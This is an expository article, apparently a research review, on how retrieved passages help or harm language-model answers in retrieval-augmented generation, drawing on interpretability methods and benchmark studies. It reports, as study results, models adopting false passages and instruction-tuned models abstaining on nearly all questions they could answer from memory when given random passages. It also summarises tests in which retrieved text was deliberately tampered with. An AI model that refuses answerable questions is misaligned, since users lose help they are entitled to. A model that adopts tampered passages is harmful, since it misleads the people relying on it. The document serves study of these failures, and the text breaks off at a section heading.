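# Using model internals to tell whether retrieved context helps or harms a language model's answer

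## How a model answers from retrieved passages, and what counts as help or harm

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages from a text collection and places them in a language model's prompt, next to the question. The term comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which combined two kinds of memory. The first is parametric knowledge, which is stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The second is the text collection, which people can inspect, correct or replace when facts change. RAG lets a model answer questions that its training data did not cover, but it requires extra storage and computation, as *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) notes.

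A retrieved passage that contains the right answer can help a model answer a question it would otherwise have got wrong. But the search can also add false or unrelated text to the prompt, which can make the model answer wrongly when it would have been right without it. Researchers have looked for signs of help and harm in the model's internals, the numbers it computes between receiving the prompt and producing the answer.

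### One question, step by step

TriviaQA, a public set of trivia questions with supporting documents, includes the question of which island in Kent is the second largest of England's isles. The answer is the Isle of Sheppey. Without retrieval, a model receives only the question and must answer from knowledge stored in its parameters.

To prepare for retrieval, an operator cuts a text collection into short passages and computes a vector for each, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) used a collection of about 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), cut into 256-word chunks. When the question about Kent arrives, the retriever computes a vector for it too and returns the passages whose vectors match it best. Yeh and Li kept the top 20. Software then assembles a prompt from an instruction,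 the passages and the question. In *LLM Microscope*, for example, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) instructed the model to use the context and to answer with a single word or phrase.

The model then generates its answer one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the whole prompt. Yeh and Li write this as ŷ ~ p(Y | I, q, S), where I is the instruction, q the question and S the set of retrieved passages. The expression does not distinguish trustworthy passages from the rest. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The 2020 paper did fine-tune its generator to work with retrieved text, but *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) simply fetched text from Wikipedia and concatenated it with the question.

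In an experiment, an answer counts as right if it matches a list of accepted strings or, where no string matches exactly, if another model judges it correct. Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. The lists can be loose. For the Kent question, TriviaQA accepts four strings, including the misspelling "Isle of Sheppy" and "Shurland Hall", a house on the island.

### Inside the transformer

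The models in these studies are decoder-only transformers, the design that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as standard for OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A transformer assigns a vector to every token of the prompt and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update at each layer as a sum:

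h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i after layer l, a is the output of that layer's attention heads, and f is the output of its feed-forward part. Each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, so researchers call the running total for each token the residual stream. Every component takes its input from this stream and adds its output to it.

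An attention head assigns weights to the current token and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of information from them to the current token's vector. A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes that components pass information across layers and positions only through the residual stream. In RAG, the word "Sheppey" in a passage can therefore affect the answer only if attention heads carry information from the passage's tokens to later ones.

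A small set of attention heads does much of the literal copying from retrieved passages. These "retrieval heads" typically make up under 5% of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026). *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes the test that identifies them. Experimenters hide a text span containing the answer among irrelevant passages and ask the model the question. They score each head by the fraction of answer tokens it "copied", meaning that its strongest attention was on the same token in the hidden span when the model generated it. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which masking these heads sharply reduced factual accuracy on long prompts, while masking other heads did not.

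The criterion can miss heads that support paraphrase or reasoning. It also doesn't measure truth, so a head that copied "Thanet" from a false passage would score as high as one that copied "Sheppey" from an accurate one. For relevance, however, *AttnComp* (2025) compared attention weights in three models of seven to eight billion parameters and found middle-layer heads that gave noticeably more attention to relevant evidence than to the surrounding text.

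Feed-forward layers are usually thought to add recalled knowledge. Each layer compares the hidden state with many learned "key" vectors, each paired with a "value" vector. It outputs the sum of the values, weighted by how strongly the hidden state activates their keys. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectured that a key captures a pattern in the input and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow. If so, a prompt about Kent and islands would activate certain keys, and their values would raise the probability of certain island names.

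*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents this as one interpretation of the feed-forward layer, and the roles of attention and feed-forward layers overlap. Feed-forward layers also process the passage's own tokens and the information attention has just brought in from them, while *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites work that found a memory-retrieving mechanism in attention heads. Any score that equates attention with the passage and feed-forward layers with memory is therefore an approximation.

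Many experiments focus on the last token of the prompt. Attention gives that position access to everything before it, and its final hidden state determines the probabilities for the first token of the answer. Yeh and Li chose it for this reason. Liu and colleagues also took hidden states from the step that generates the first answer token, before the model's own output can influence them.

### The logit lens, probes and AUC

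At the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix W, to get one number per vocabulary item. The softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities. Hidden states have the same size at every layer, as *The Latin Substrate* (2026) points out in its account of the method, so a researcher can apply the same conversion early:

p(l) = softmax(W h(l))

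The logit lens converts an intermediate hidden state into a probability distribution over next words, without any training. For the Kent question, it might give nonsense at an early layer, "island" at a middle one and the first piece of "Sheppey" near the end. This example is imagined, but it is typical of the pattern people look for.

However, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for several models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some vocabulary items over others, and its predictions diverged from the final output by around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. To address these problems, they developed the tuned lens, which adds a small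 trained correction for each layer before the unembedding step. *The Latin Substrate* used the logit lens without this correction but restricted its analysis to the last ten layers.

The lens has another limit that no correction removes. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) classes what the lens can decode as representational evidence, not causal evidence. A word may be decodable from a hidden state but play no part in the computation that follows. To establish a causal role, experimenters have to alter the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

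A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict a property of the input or the answer, such as whether the prompt contained a correct passage. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. Liu and colleagues used a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

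Probes need labels chosen in advance, and the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, warns in its teaching notes that the results may not reflect how the model works internally on its original task. Belrose and colleagues add that probes can come to rely on spurious features. For example, if every false passage in a training set came from an automatic rewrite and every true one came straight from Wikipedia, a probe could separate them by traces of the rewriting. It would then fail on false text that a person wrote.

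Researchers often judge a probe or any other score by its AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose a confidence score assigns 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three right answers, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two wrong ones. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher score in five, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

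A useless method can have high accuracy without having a high AUC. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, on the model Gemma 2 9B, always predicting the more common outcome was accurate 73.5% of the time but had an AUC of exactly 0.5. However, AUC measures only ranking, so it doesn't show where to set the cut-off that a working filter needs.

### Four kinds of passage

The table lists four kinds of passages, giving an invented example of each for the Kent question and the nearest label in two of the studies. Polluted context is retrieved text that includes incorrect, distracting or irrelevant passages.

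| Kind | Definition | Invented example | Liu and colleagues | Yeh and Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | On topic; supports the right answer | "The Isle of Sheppey in Kent is the second largest of England's isles." | correct | relevant |
| Incorrect | On topic; states a wrong answer | "The Isle of Thanet in Kent is the second largest of England's isles." | incorrect | distracting |
| Distracting | Resembles the topic; does not contain the answer | "Kent has a long coastline with several islands and marshes." | no such class | distracting |
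| Irrelevant | About something else | "Jonas Hanway carried an umbrella in eighteenth-century London." | irrelevant | random |

The labels do not match, which affects which results can be compared. Yeh and Li define a distracting document as one that closely resembles the question but does not support the answer. Their example question asks who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival, and the distracting passage mentions the festival and the year 1967 but not Jimi Hendrix. However, they used GPT-5 to sort the documents, and they told it to label a document as distracting also if it contradicts the right answer. Their results for "distracting" documents therefore cover both incorrect and distracting passages. Their "relevant" label is also broader than "correct", since it includes documents that supply only one step towards the answer.

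The two studies also obtained their passages differently. Yeh and Li took their relevant and distracting documents from what a retriever returned, and their random ones from another question's search results. Liu and colleagues made incorrect passages by having GPT-4o replace every reference to the right answer in a correct passage with a plausible alternative, leaving the other text unchanged. For irrelevant passages, they used the correct passage of another question, after checking that it shared no words with the answer and had low similarity to the original passage. The incorrect passages therefore match the correct ones very closely, which makes the experiment well controlled, but they are also neater than most false text a search engine would return.

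### Relevance, truth, use and improvement

Four questions about a passage are easy to confuse: whether it is relevant, whether it is true, whether the model used it, and whether it improved the answer. The umbrella sentence in the table is true but irrelevant. The Thanet sentence is relevant but false, so a model that copies "Thanet" has used the passage and answered incorrectly. Its answer is still faithful, in the technical sense that it agrees with the retrieved passages, whether or not they are true.

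A correct passage may not improve the answer, because the model might have answered "Sheppey" without it. Yeh and Li therefore call a question easy for a model if the model answers it correctly without documents, and hard otherwise. For Gemma3-27B, 150 of 200 TriviaQA questions were easy, compared with only 66 of 200 from PopQA, which was built from less commonly known facts. A good passage can do little more than confirm the model's answer to an easy question, but a bad one can lead the model to a wrong answer.

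Use is the hardest of the four to establish without looking inside the model. If a model answers "Sheppey" after reading a correct passage, it may have taken the name from the passage or from memory. A changed answer is also ambiguous because, as Yeh and Li argue, the output alone cannot show whether the model integrated the evidence, suppressed its parametric knowledge, or moved towards uncertainty or refusal. This is a good reason to look at hidden states, but a signal of use is not necessarily a signal of truth, since copying a name from a false passage may involve the same operations as copying one from a true passage.

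### Contextual log-likelihood gain

Improvement is the one of these properties that Liu and colleagues turn into a formula. Their contextual log-likelihood gain is the change in the log-probability of the right answer when a passage C accompanies the question Q:

LL(Q, C) = log p(answer | Q, C) − log p(answer | Q)

A positive value means the passage made the right answer more probable. A model produces text token by token, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If "Isle", "of" and "Sheppey" were three tokens with probabilities of 0.40, almost 1 and 0.50, the whole answer would have a probability of about 0.20.

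To compare two passages, one subtracts their gains. The result is the contextual relative utility:

ΔLL(Q, C₁, C₂) = LL(Q, C₁) − LL(Q, C₂)

In this example, the model gives the right answer that same 0.20 probability without a passage. A correct passage raises it to 0.80 and an incorrect one lowers it to 0.02 (these numbers are also invented). With natural logarithms, the correct passage has a gain of log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 and the incorrect one a gain of log(0.02/0.20) = −2.30. The relative utility of the correct passage over the incorrect one is 1.39 − (−2.30) = 3.69, which means the right answer is 40 times as probable with the correct passage as with the incorrect one.

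The no-passage term cancels in that subtraction. This is useful because prompts with and without a passage differ in their instructions as well as their content, so a gain may partly reflect the change in wording. Comparing two passages under the same instruction avoids this problem.

Some properties of the measure are worth knowing before any score tries to imitate it.

- It tracks probability, not success. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 is a gain of 2.30, though the model will almost certainly still answer wrongly. A rise from 0.98 can never gain more than 0.02.
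- Longer answers have more tokens to sum over and so tend to produce larger values. When Liu and colleagues compute relative utility from log-likelihoods, they average over the answer's tokens. The three-token example would then give 1.23 instead of 3.69, with the same sign.
- It depends on the exact string. A passage that led the model to write "Sheppey" in place of "Isle of Sheppey" could lower the measured probability of an answer that any reader would accept.
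- Its sign is no verdict on truth. The umbrella sentence might well have a negative gain, and a passage that wrongly made Sheppey the third largest island could have a positive one, simply because it mentions the name.

The larger difficulty is that the formula requires the right answer, which researchers have for TriviaQA questions but a deployed system lacks. Using the model's own answer instead would not work. If an incorrect passage led the model to answer "Thanet", the probability of "Thanet" would rise sharply, and the passage would appear very helpful.

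At that moment, the system has the question, the passage, the model's output and, if the operator can run the model directly, all of the model's hidden states and attention weights. Liu and colleagues therefore used only internals to build a proxy for the gain. It uses one score for how closely the answer follows the passage and another for how much the feed-forward layers contribute.

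## Why incorrect and irrelevant passages mislead models

One incorrect passage can halve the number of questions a model answers correctly. Liu and colleagues measured this by asking six models TriviaQA questions under four conditions: no passage, a correct passage, an incorrect passage and an irrelevant passage.

Liu and colleagues kept a question only if one of TriviaQA's supporting documents contained an accepted answer and at least 60% of the entities (people, places and so on) in the question. That document became the correct passage, and GPT-4o summarised it if it was longer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o then edited the correct passage to make the incorrect one. Irrelevant passages came from other questions, and their vectors had to have a cosine similarity below 0.3 with the correct passage's vector. They give two sizes for the dataset, 6,557 questions in the main text and 11,683 in an appendix,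 without explaining the difference. At either size, gaps of more than about five points are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Model | No passage | Correct | Incorrect | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 70.8% | 88.8% | 35.8% | 57.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1% | 83.3% | 34.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.1% | 84.5% | 31.4% | 46.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.9% | 90.6% | 40.6% | 72.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.8% | 85.6% | 33.2% | 48.8% |
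| Qwen 2.5 3B | 43.5% | 81.5% | 30.1% | 29.3% |

Five of the six models lost between 22 and 35 percentage points when they received an incorrect passage. Irrelevant passages usually caused smaller losses, from 2 points for Gemma 2 9B to 15 for Llama 2 7B. The exception was Qwen 2.5 3B, which did about as badly with an irrelevant passage as with an incorrect one.

Liu and colleagues marked unanswered questions as wrong, so the lost accuracy may reflect refusals as well as false answers. The models answered 30% to 41% of questions correctly despite an incorrect passage. They probably recalled some of those answers from memory, but GPT-4o may also have left clues to the right answer in the text it edited.

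### When only some of the passages are false

A deployed system usually retrieves several passages, and only some of them may be false. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, tested this case with 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. Each question came with three passages, of which none, one, two or all three were false. The study's main measure is the Parametric Override Rate. If W is the set of questions that a model answers correctly with no passages, and E(c) is the subset of W that it gets wrong with passages of type c, then

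POR(c) = |E(c)| / |W|

Restricting the measure to W excludes questions that the model could not answer anyway. GPT-4o answered 74 of the 100 questions correctly without passages, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) ran a similar test on deliberate tampering, in which someone alters retrieved text before it reaches the model. Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, received three passages about well-known facts. Simple rules changed a name or number, or inserted a negation, in up to three of them. Fasolino's "fooled rate" is the share of answers that were correct with the original passages and became wrong with the edited ones.

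| False passages out of three | Override rate, GPT-4o (Yigit-Sert) | Override rate, Llama 3.1 8B (Yigit-Sert) | Fooled rate (Fasolino) | Answers containing the false detail (Fasolino) | Refusals (Fasolino) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

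Most of the effect in the override rates was present even without false passages. With supposedly clean passages, GPT-4o failed 38% of the questions it had answered correctly from memory. Those passages came from an automatic search of Wikipedia, and Yigit-Sert suggests that some contained noise or incomplete evidence. In the terms used here, some were probably distracting. Replacing all three passages with false ones raised the failure rate by 19 points for GPT-4o (14 of 74 questions) and 15 points for Llama. The Llama figures are based on few questions. The small dip between two and three false passages amounts to one question, and the published rates fit a total of 48 questions, not 49.

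False passages also made wrong answers sound more certain. Yigit-Sert labelled the wording of each answer by hand as hedged (0), neutral (1) or definite (2). With three false passages, wrong answers scored on average 1.61 points higher for GPT-4o and 1.59 points higher for Llama than wrong answers with clean passages. With one false passage, the differences were 1.17 and 0.87. Because the scale stops at 2, wrong answers with clean passages averaged at most about 0.4, so more than half of them must have been hedged. The models apparently gave vague answers when the passages were poor but not false, and stated errors as fact when the passages were false. For instance, when asked how many neurons the human brain has, one model gave the usual estimate of 86 billion from memory, but answered "approximately 97 billion" after reading misleading passages. These labels describe tone, which need not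 match the probability that the model assigned to the answer.

Fasolino's fooled rate rises much more steeply, from 0.4% to 72%, but it also includes refusals. With three edited passages, 63% of answers were refusals and only 15% contained the false detail. Of the answers that repeated a false detail, 58% also declined to commit to it, so a refusal doesn't prove that the model disregarded the false text.

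The steepness is also uncertain. The editing rules often didn't apply to a passage, so the table's rows contain different mixes of questions. The model refused 31% of the time in the row with no edits, but only 12% in a separate run of all the questions with clean passages. The test used just 37 distinct questions, and the 95% interval for three edited passages runs from 51.5% to 92%. Fasolino also corrected this measurement and withdrew several claims from an earlier version after finding that its "clean" baseline contained an edited passage.

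### How the instruction turns errors into refusals

Fasolino instructed the model to answer only from the context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". When the three passages were true but off topic, the model refused in all 147 runs. Yet with no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, it answered these questions correctly 83.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% with clean retrieved passages. For example, when asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages but refused when the search had missed the relevant text.

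Liu and colleagues used a more permissive prompt that didn't mention refusing, and Llama 3 8B still answered 57.9% of questions correctly with an irrelevant passage. The two studies used different models and questions, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to the instruction.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested GPT-4 on the same kinds of questions under three instructions. The strict version required it to use only the context, the standard one asked it to use the context, and the loose one invited it to use its own judgement as well. Under the loose instruction, GPT-4 followed the context less often than under the strict one, and its use of the context fell more steeply as the probability of its original answer rose. The wording of the prompt thus changes how much the model relies on its memory, which matters when comparing rates of "context reliance" across studies.

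An instruction has limited effect when nothing in the passages indicates their quality. Yigit-Sert's prompt asked the models to choose the most reliable information if passages conflicted. But three false passages may conflict only with what the model learned in training, not with each other.

### Passages that resemble the question

An option to refuse also works less well when a passage is close to the question's topic. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, instructed models to answer from a passage or else to output "NO-RESPONSE". They then defined the distracting effect of a passage p for a question q as the probability that the model would not refuse:

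DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

They first used a separate model to exclude passages that stated or implied the right answer, so an ideal model would refuse every time and score 0. The scores clustered near 0 and near 1, which means that models, including Llama 3.1 8B, were often almost certain to answer from a passage that did not contain the answer. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B refused every time in Fasolino's newer test. The most likely reason for the difference is that Fasolino's passages were unrelated to the questions, while many of the passages here were closely related to them.

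A distracting passage can come close to answering the question. In one example, the question was when Abraham Lincoln was born, and the passage gave the birth date of his eldest son, Robert Todd Lincoln. It had the right surname, the right kind of event and a date in the right format. Amiraz and colleagues also had a model write passages that presented a wrong answer as hypothetical, denied it, or marked it as uncertain, so a careful reader would not take it as fact.

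Search systems tend to select for this resemblance. Across several retrieval methods, the highest-ranked irrelevant passages had the largest distracting effects. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results, raised the average distracting effect among the top five. Amiraz and colleagues argue that a passage that misleads the search system is also more likely to mislead the model that reads it. A better search system may therefore return fewer irrelevant passages, but those it does return could do more harm.

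The measure wrongly counts a model as distracted when it ignores the passage and answers correctly from memory. The researchers therefore use it to rank passages for the same question, not to estimate how often models give wrong answers. The rankings were similar across seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Passages with higher scores also reduced accuracy more when they appeared beside a correct passage, so the score seems to track real harm.

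### Attention heads that carry the wrong answer

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) looked for the attention heads that shape the answer when a prompt contradicts the model's memory. The study scored each head by its importance for the remembered answer and for the answer in the prompt. It called the top 5% on the first score "memory heads" and the top 5% on the second "context heads". The two groups moved different information to the last token, and the study located the conflict at the point where that information is combined.

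This fits the additive structure of the residual stream. If one set of heads adds information favouring "Sheppey" and another adds information favouring "Thanet", the final hidden state contains both, and the model outputs the word with the higher score. This process does not require checking whether the passage is true.

The evidence that attention heads carry context to the answer is strong, and it agrees with earlier experiments in which masking retrieval heads reduced accuracy on long prompts. The division of these heads into two fixed groups is less certain. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, object that the method examines each head in isolation, and found that the heads involved change with the type of fact.

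### Context words become more likely, whatever their relevance

Copying an answer from a passage makes sense when the passage addresses the question, but Niu and colleagues found that a model also gives a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. They call this effect contextual entrainment. For example, a model asked about the colour of mangoes gave "Promotion" a higher probability when that single word came before the question.

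The researchers tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters on simple facts, such as capitals and the colours of fruit. Before each question they placed one of four contexts:

- a true statement of the same type about something else ("bananas are white" inside, before a question about mangoes);
- a true statement of an unrelated type ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa");
- a single random word;
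- a false statement of the same type ("bananas are green" inside).

In every model, the word from the context became more likely. Its probability was typically between 0.00001 and 0.001 without context, and a distracting context could multiply that by 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. The false statements concerned a different subject from the question and didn't contradict its answer, so this effect is separate from a conflict between the passage and the model's memory.

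Entrainment differs from the better-known copying of sequences because the repeated word needs no cue. In sequence copying, a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. To find the attention heads responsible for entrainment, Niu and colleagues attached an on/off switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B. They used gradient descent to find a small set whose removal most increased the right answer's lead over the distracting one. The set contained 30 to 110 heads, depending on the type of fact, or roughly 3% to 11% of the total.

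For capital cities, switching off 36 attention heads was enough to suppress the distracting answers. One prompt gave Moscow as the capital of Germany, then required the model to name the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" ranked second and fourth among the model's predictions, but fell to 53rd and 68th with the heads switched off. "Berlin" does not appear in the sentence about Germany, so these heads seem to do more than copy words. Switching them off lowered accuracy on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation tasks by at most about 3 points.

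This is the best-supported of the proposed causes, because the effect largely disappeared when the researchers changed the model's internals. But they measured how far a distracting context pushed the model towards a wrong answer, and in the capital-city test the correct capital remained the top prediction throughout. On average, the distracting context raised the logit (the score before softmax) of the distracting word from 8.75 to 12.99. It also raised the correct capital's logit, from 19.51 to 20.68, because a statement about another capital makes the type of answer clearer. The gap between them shrank from 10.76 to 7.69. Since softmax exponentiates logits, the correct capital went from about 47,000 times as probable as the distracting word to about 2,200 times.

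Entrainment alone is unlikely to explain why Llama 3 8B lost half its correct answers in the TriviaQA test, because even a hundredfold increase raises a probability of 0.00001 to only 0.001. Entrainment could decide the outcome when the right answer has only a narrow lead, and an incorrect passage that answers the question directly should have a stronger effect. But Niu and colleagues didn't use standard RAG datasets, so the number of real errors entrainment causes is unknown.

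### Training that rarely includes bad context

A broader explanation is that models learn to trust context because the context in their training data is usually helpful. Liu and colleagues suspect this is why the models they studied answered worse after reading an irrelevant passage, even though the models could often tell it from a correct one.

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) provide some indirect support in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*. They start from a similar intuition, that noisy passages mislead language models because the models are not trained on retrieved passages. In their tests of Llama 2 13B, a random passage sharply reduced accuracy on all five question sets. On two of them, the model did worse even with the top Google result than with no passage. Both sets contained questions that require unstated intermediate steps, such as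 whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros.

Yoran and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on a small set of questions (1,000 for simple factual ones). Each training example paired a question and its right answer with a top search result, a low-ranked one or a random passage, in equal proportions. The model could reduce its training error by using helpful passages and ignoring the others. When given random passages, it did about as well as a model fine-tuned without retrieval. Training on the mixture also made it much more robust than training on top results alone. Amiraz and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on especially distracting passages were up to 7.5% more accurate than models fine-tuned on conventional RAG data.

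These results show that a little training on bad context can fix much of the problem, but not that a lack of such training caused it, since fine-tuning could suppress a tendency that arose in some other way. Testing the explanation properly would require training otherwise identical models on data with different shares of unhelpful context, which none of these studies did. The evidence for this cause remains weak, though the explanation is plausible and is compatible with entrainment, since training produces the heads that carry context words forward.

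### Uncertain memory and plausible errors

A passage should more easily displace an answer that the model gave with low confidence. Wu and colleagues tested this with 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug dosages, news and Olympic records. They altered the answer in a relevant document by varying amounts and checked whether the model kept its original answer, adopted the altered one or gave neither.

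When the model's original answer was right and the document was wrong, the rate of adoption varied widely:

| Model | Adopted the document's wrong answer | Kept its own right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% |

A model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it resisted false passages. GPT-4o ranked above the others on a public leaderboard at the time, but it adopted false answers almost twice as often as Claude Opus. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. The dataset also contains far more errors than an ordinary search would return.

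Models that provided token probabilities followed the document less often when the probability of their original answer was higher. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45 depending on the subject. At the steepest slope, a 10-point higher probability was associated with a 4.5-point lower chance of following the document. Across the whole range from 0 to 1, the drop is only 10 to 45 points, so high confidence offers partial protection at best. This is also only a correlation, since questions that a model answers confidently may concern more famous topics or differ in other ways that make a false document easier to reject.

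Models were also more likely to accept small errors than large ones. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 1975 as the year Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee (the right answer is 1976). It switched to 1965 when the document gave that year, but kept 1975 when the document gave 1899 or 2053. Similarly, models were more likely to accept a slightly altered name than a comical one. A sense of the plausible range seems to protect models in these cases, but it doesn't help against wrong answers within that range. The incorrect passages that GPT-4o wrote for Liu and colleagues contained such answers because the instructions asked for plausible alternatives.

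When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to a prompt containing a false one, GPT-4o's rate of adopting wrong answers fell from 58.2% to 38.3%. But the extra text also reduced accuracy when the original document was correct, especially for Claude Opus, which fell from 93.9% to 84.3%.

GPT-4o followed the document in 90.3% of cases where only the document was right and in 60.8% of cases where only the model's original answer was right. Part of this gap may reflect the model's confidence in its original answer rather than any assessment of whether the document was true. The original answer was wrong in the first group and right in the second, and models tend to give wrong answers lower probabilities.

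## How hidden states shift with each kind of passage

Yeh and Li measured how far a retrieved passage moves a model's hidden state from the one it computes for the question alone. Random passages moved the state furthest, while relevant ones moved it little, even when the model could not answer the question unaided. This is surprising because relevant passages can supply information the model lacks.

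Yeh and Li tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma3-27B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B, which are further trained to follow requests. They gave each model 200 questions from each of four sets: TriviaQA, PopQA, Natural Questions (real Google queries) and StrategyQA (yes/no questions that take several unstated steps to answer). In the main experiment, each prompt contained one passage or none, and they compared the hidden states of the prompt's last token. A person checked samples of the automatic labels, agreed with all the "relevant" ones, and found that fewer than 5% of the "distracting" passages offered indirect support for the answer.

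### Plots and probes

The main results are plots made with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Yeh and Li kept two of these directions out of the thousands in a hidden state. In the final-layer plots, prompts with relevant passages lie near prompts with none, and prompts with random passages lie far away. The results for distracting passages are described less consistently. According to one caption, prompts with passages that resemble the question lie close to those with none, but Yeh and Li later describe a large drift for distracting passages too.

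Groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may still be separate in other directions. Yeh and Li therefore trained linear probes to tell pairs of conditions apart. They used PCA to reduce each state to 16 numbers, scaled it to length 1, trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. Besides accuracy, they reported the average distance from the probe's decision boundary:

d = (1/N) Σ |w·xᵢ + b| / ‖w‖

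Here xᵢ is one of N test states, and w and b are the probe's learned weights and offset. High accuracy with a small distance means two groups are distinct but close together. The table gives the TriviaQA results, with distances in the order Gemma, Llama, Qwen.

| Conditions compared | Layer | Accuracy | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage / random | Final | 0.98–1.00 | 0.78, 0.71, 0.54 |
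| No passage / relevant | Final | High | 0.31, 0.43, 0.25 |
| Relevant / relevant plus distracting | Final | 0.60–0.70 | 0.22, 0.20, 0.26 |
| Relevant / random | Early | 0.49–0.64 | 0.18, 0.13, 0.14 |
| No passage / relevant | Middle | High | 0.54, 0.57, 0.44 |

The first two rows support the main finding that random passages move the state further than relevant ones. They also show that relevant passages change the state consistently enough for a probe to detect. Part of that change may come from having a passage in the prompt, whatever its content. Comparing relevant with random passages would avoid this problem, but the study includes that comparison only for an early layer.

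No probe test compares relevant with distracting passages, includes base models (the versions before instruction tuning), or adds random passages to a relevant one. Conclusions about those cases are based only on the plots.

### Large shifts and refusals

Yeh and Li also computed the cosine similarity between the hidden states with and without a passage. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. Models were much more likely to abstain when the similarity was low. Most of the drift caused by random passages disappeared in the plots for base models.

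The answers changed just as sharply. These are the TriviaQA results for Gemma3-27B on easy and hard questions:

| Version | Passage | Easy: right | Easy: wrong | Easy: abstained | Hard: right | Hard: wrong | Hard: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Relevant | 92.4% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 52.5% | 35.6% | 11.9% |
| Base | Distracting | 79.5% | 15.8% | 4.7% | 14.8% | 72.4% | 12.8% |
| Base | Random | 89.4% | 6.8% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 65.4% | 19.0% |
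| Instruction-tuned | Relevant | 90.4% | 6.5% | 3.1% | 65.2% | 27.8% | 7.0% |
| Instruction-tuned | Distracting | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% | 0.7% | 25.1% | 74.2% |
| Instruction-tuned | Random | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 98.1% |

With a random passage, the base model answered 89.4% of easy questions correctly. The instruction-tuned model answered 1.7% correctly and abstained on 97.6%. It had answered all of these questions without a passage, so it presumably still had the knowledge but did not use it.

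Llama 4 showed the same pattern less strongly. On easy TriviaQA questions with a random passage, its base version answered 91.0% correctly, while its instruction-tuned version answered 38.7% correctly and abstained on 58.8%. Qwen's developers did not release a base version for comparison. Base models also abstain sometimes, as Gemma's did on 35.8% of hard Natural Questions items with a random passage.

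A refusal usually opens with different words from a short factual answer. The final state determines the first word, so it should be very different when a model is about to refuse. This would explain why base models show both a smaller shift and fewer refusals. The explanation is still an inference, because Yeh and Li did not alter the states to see whether refusals followed.

### Training and the habit of refusing

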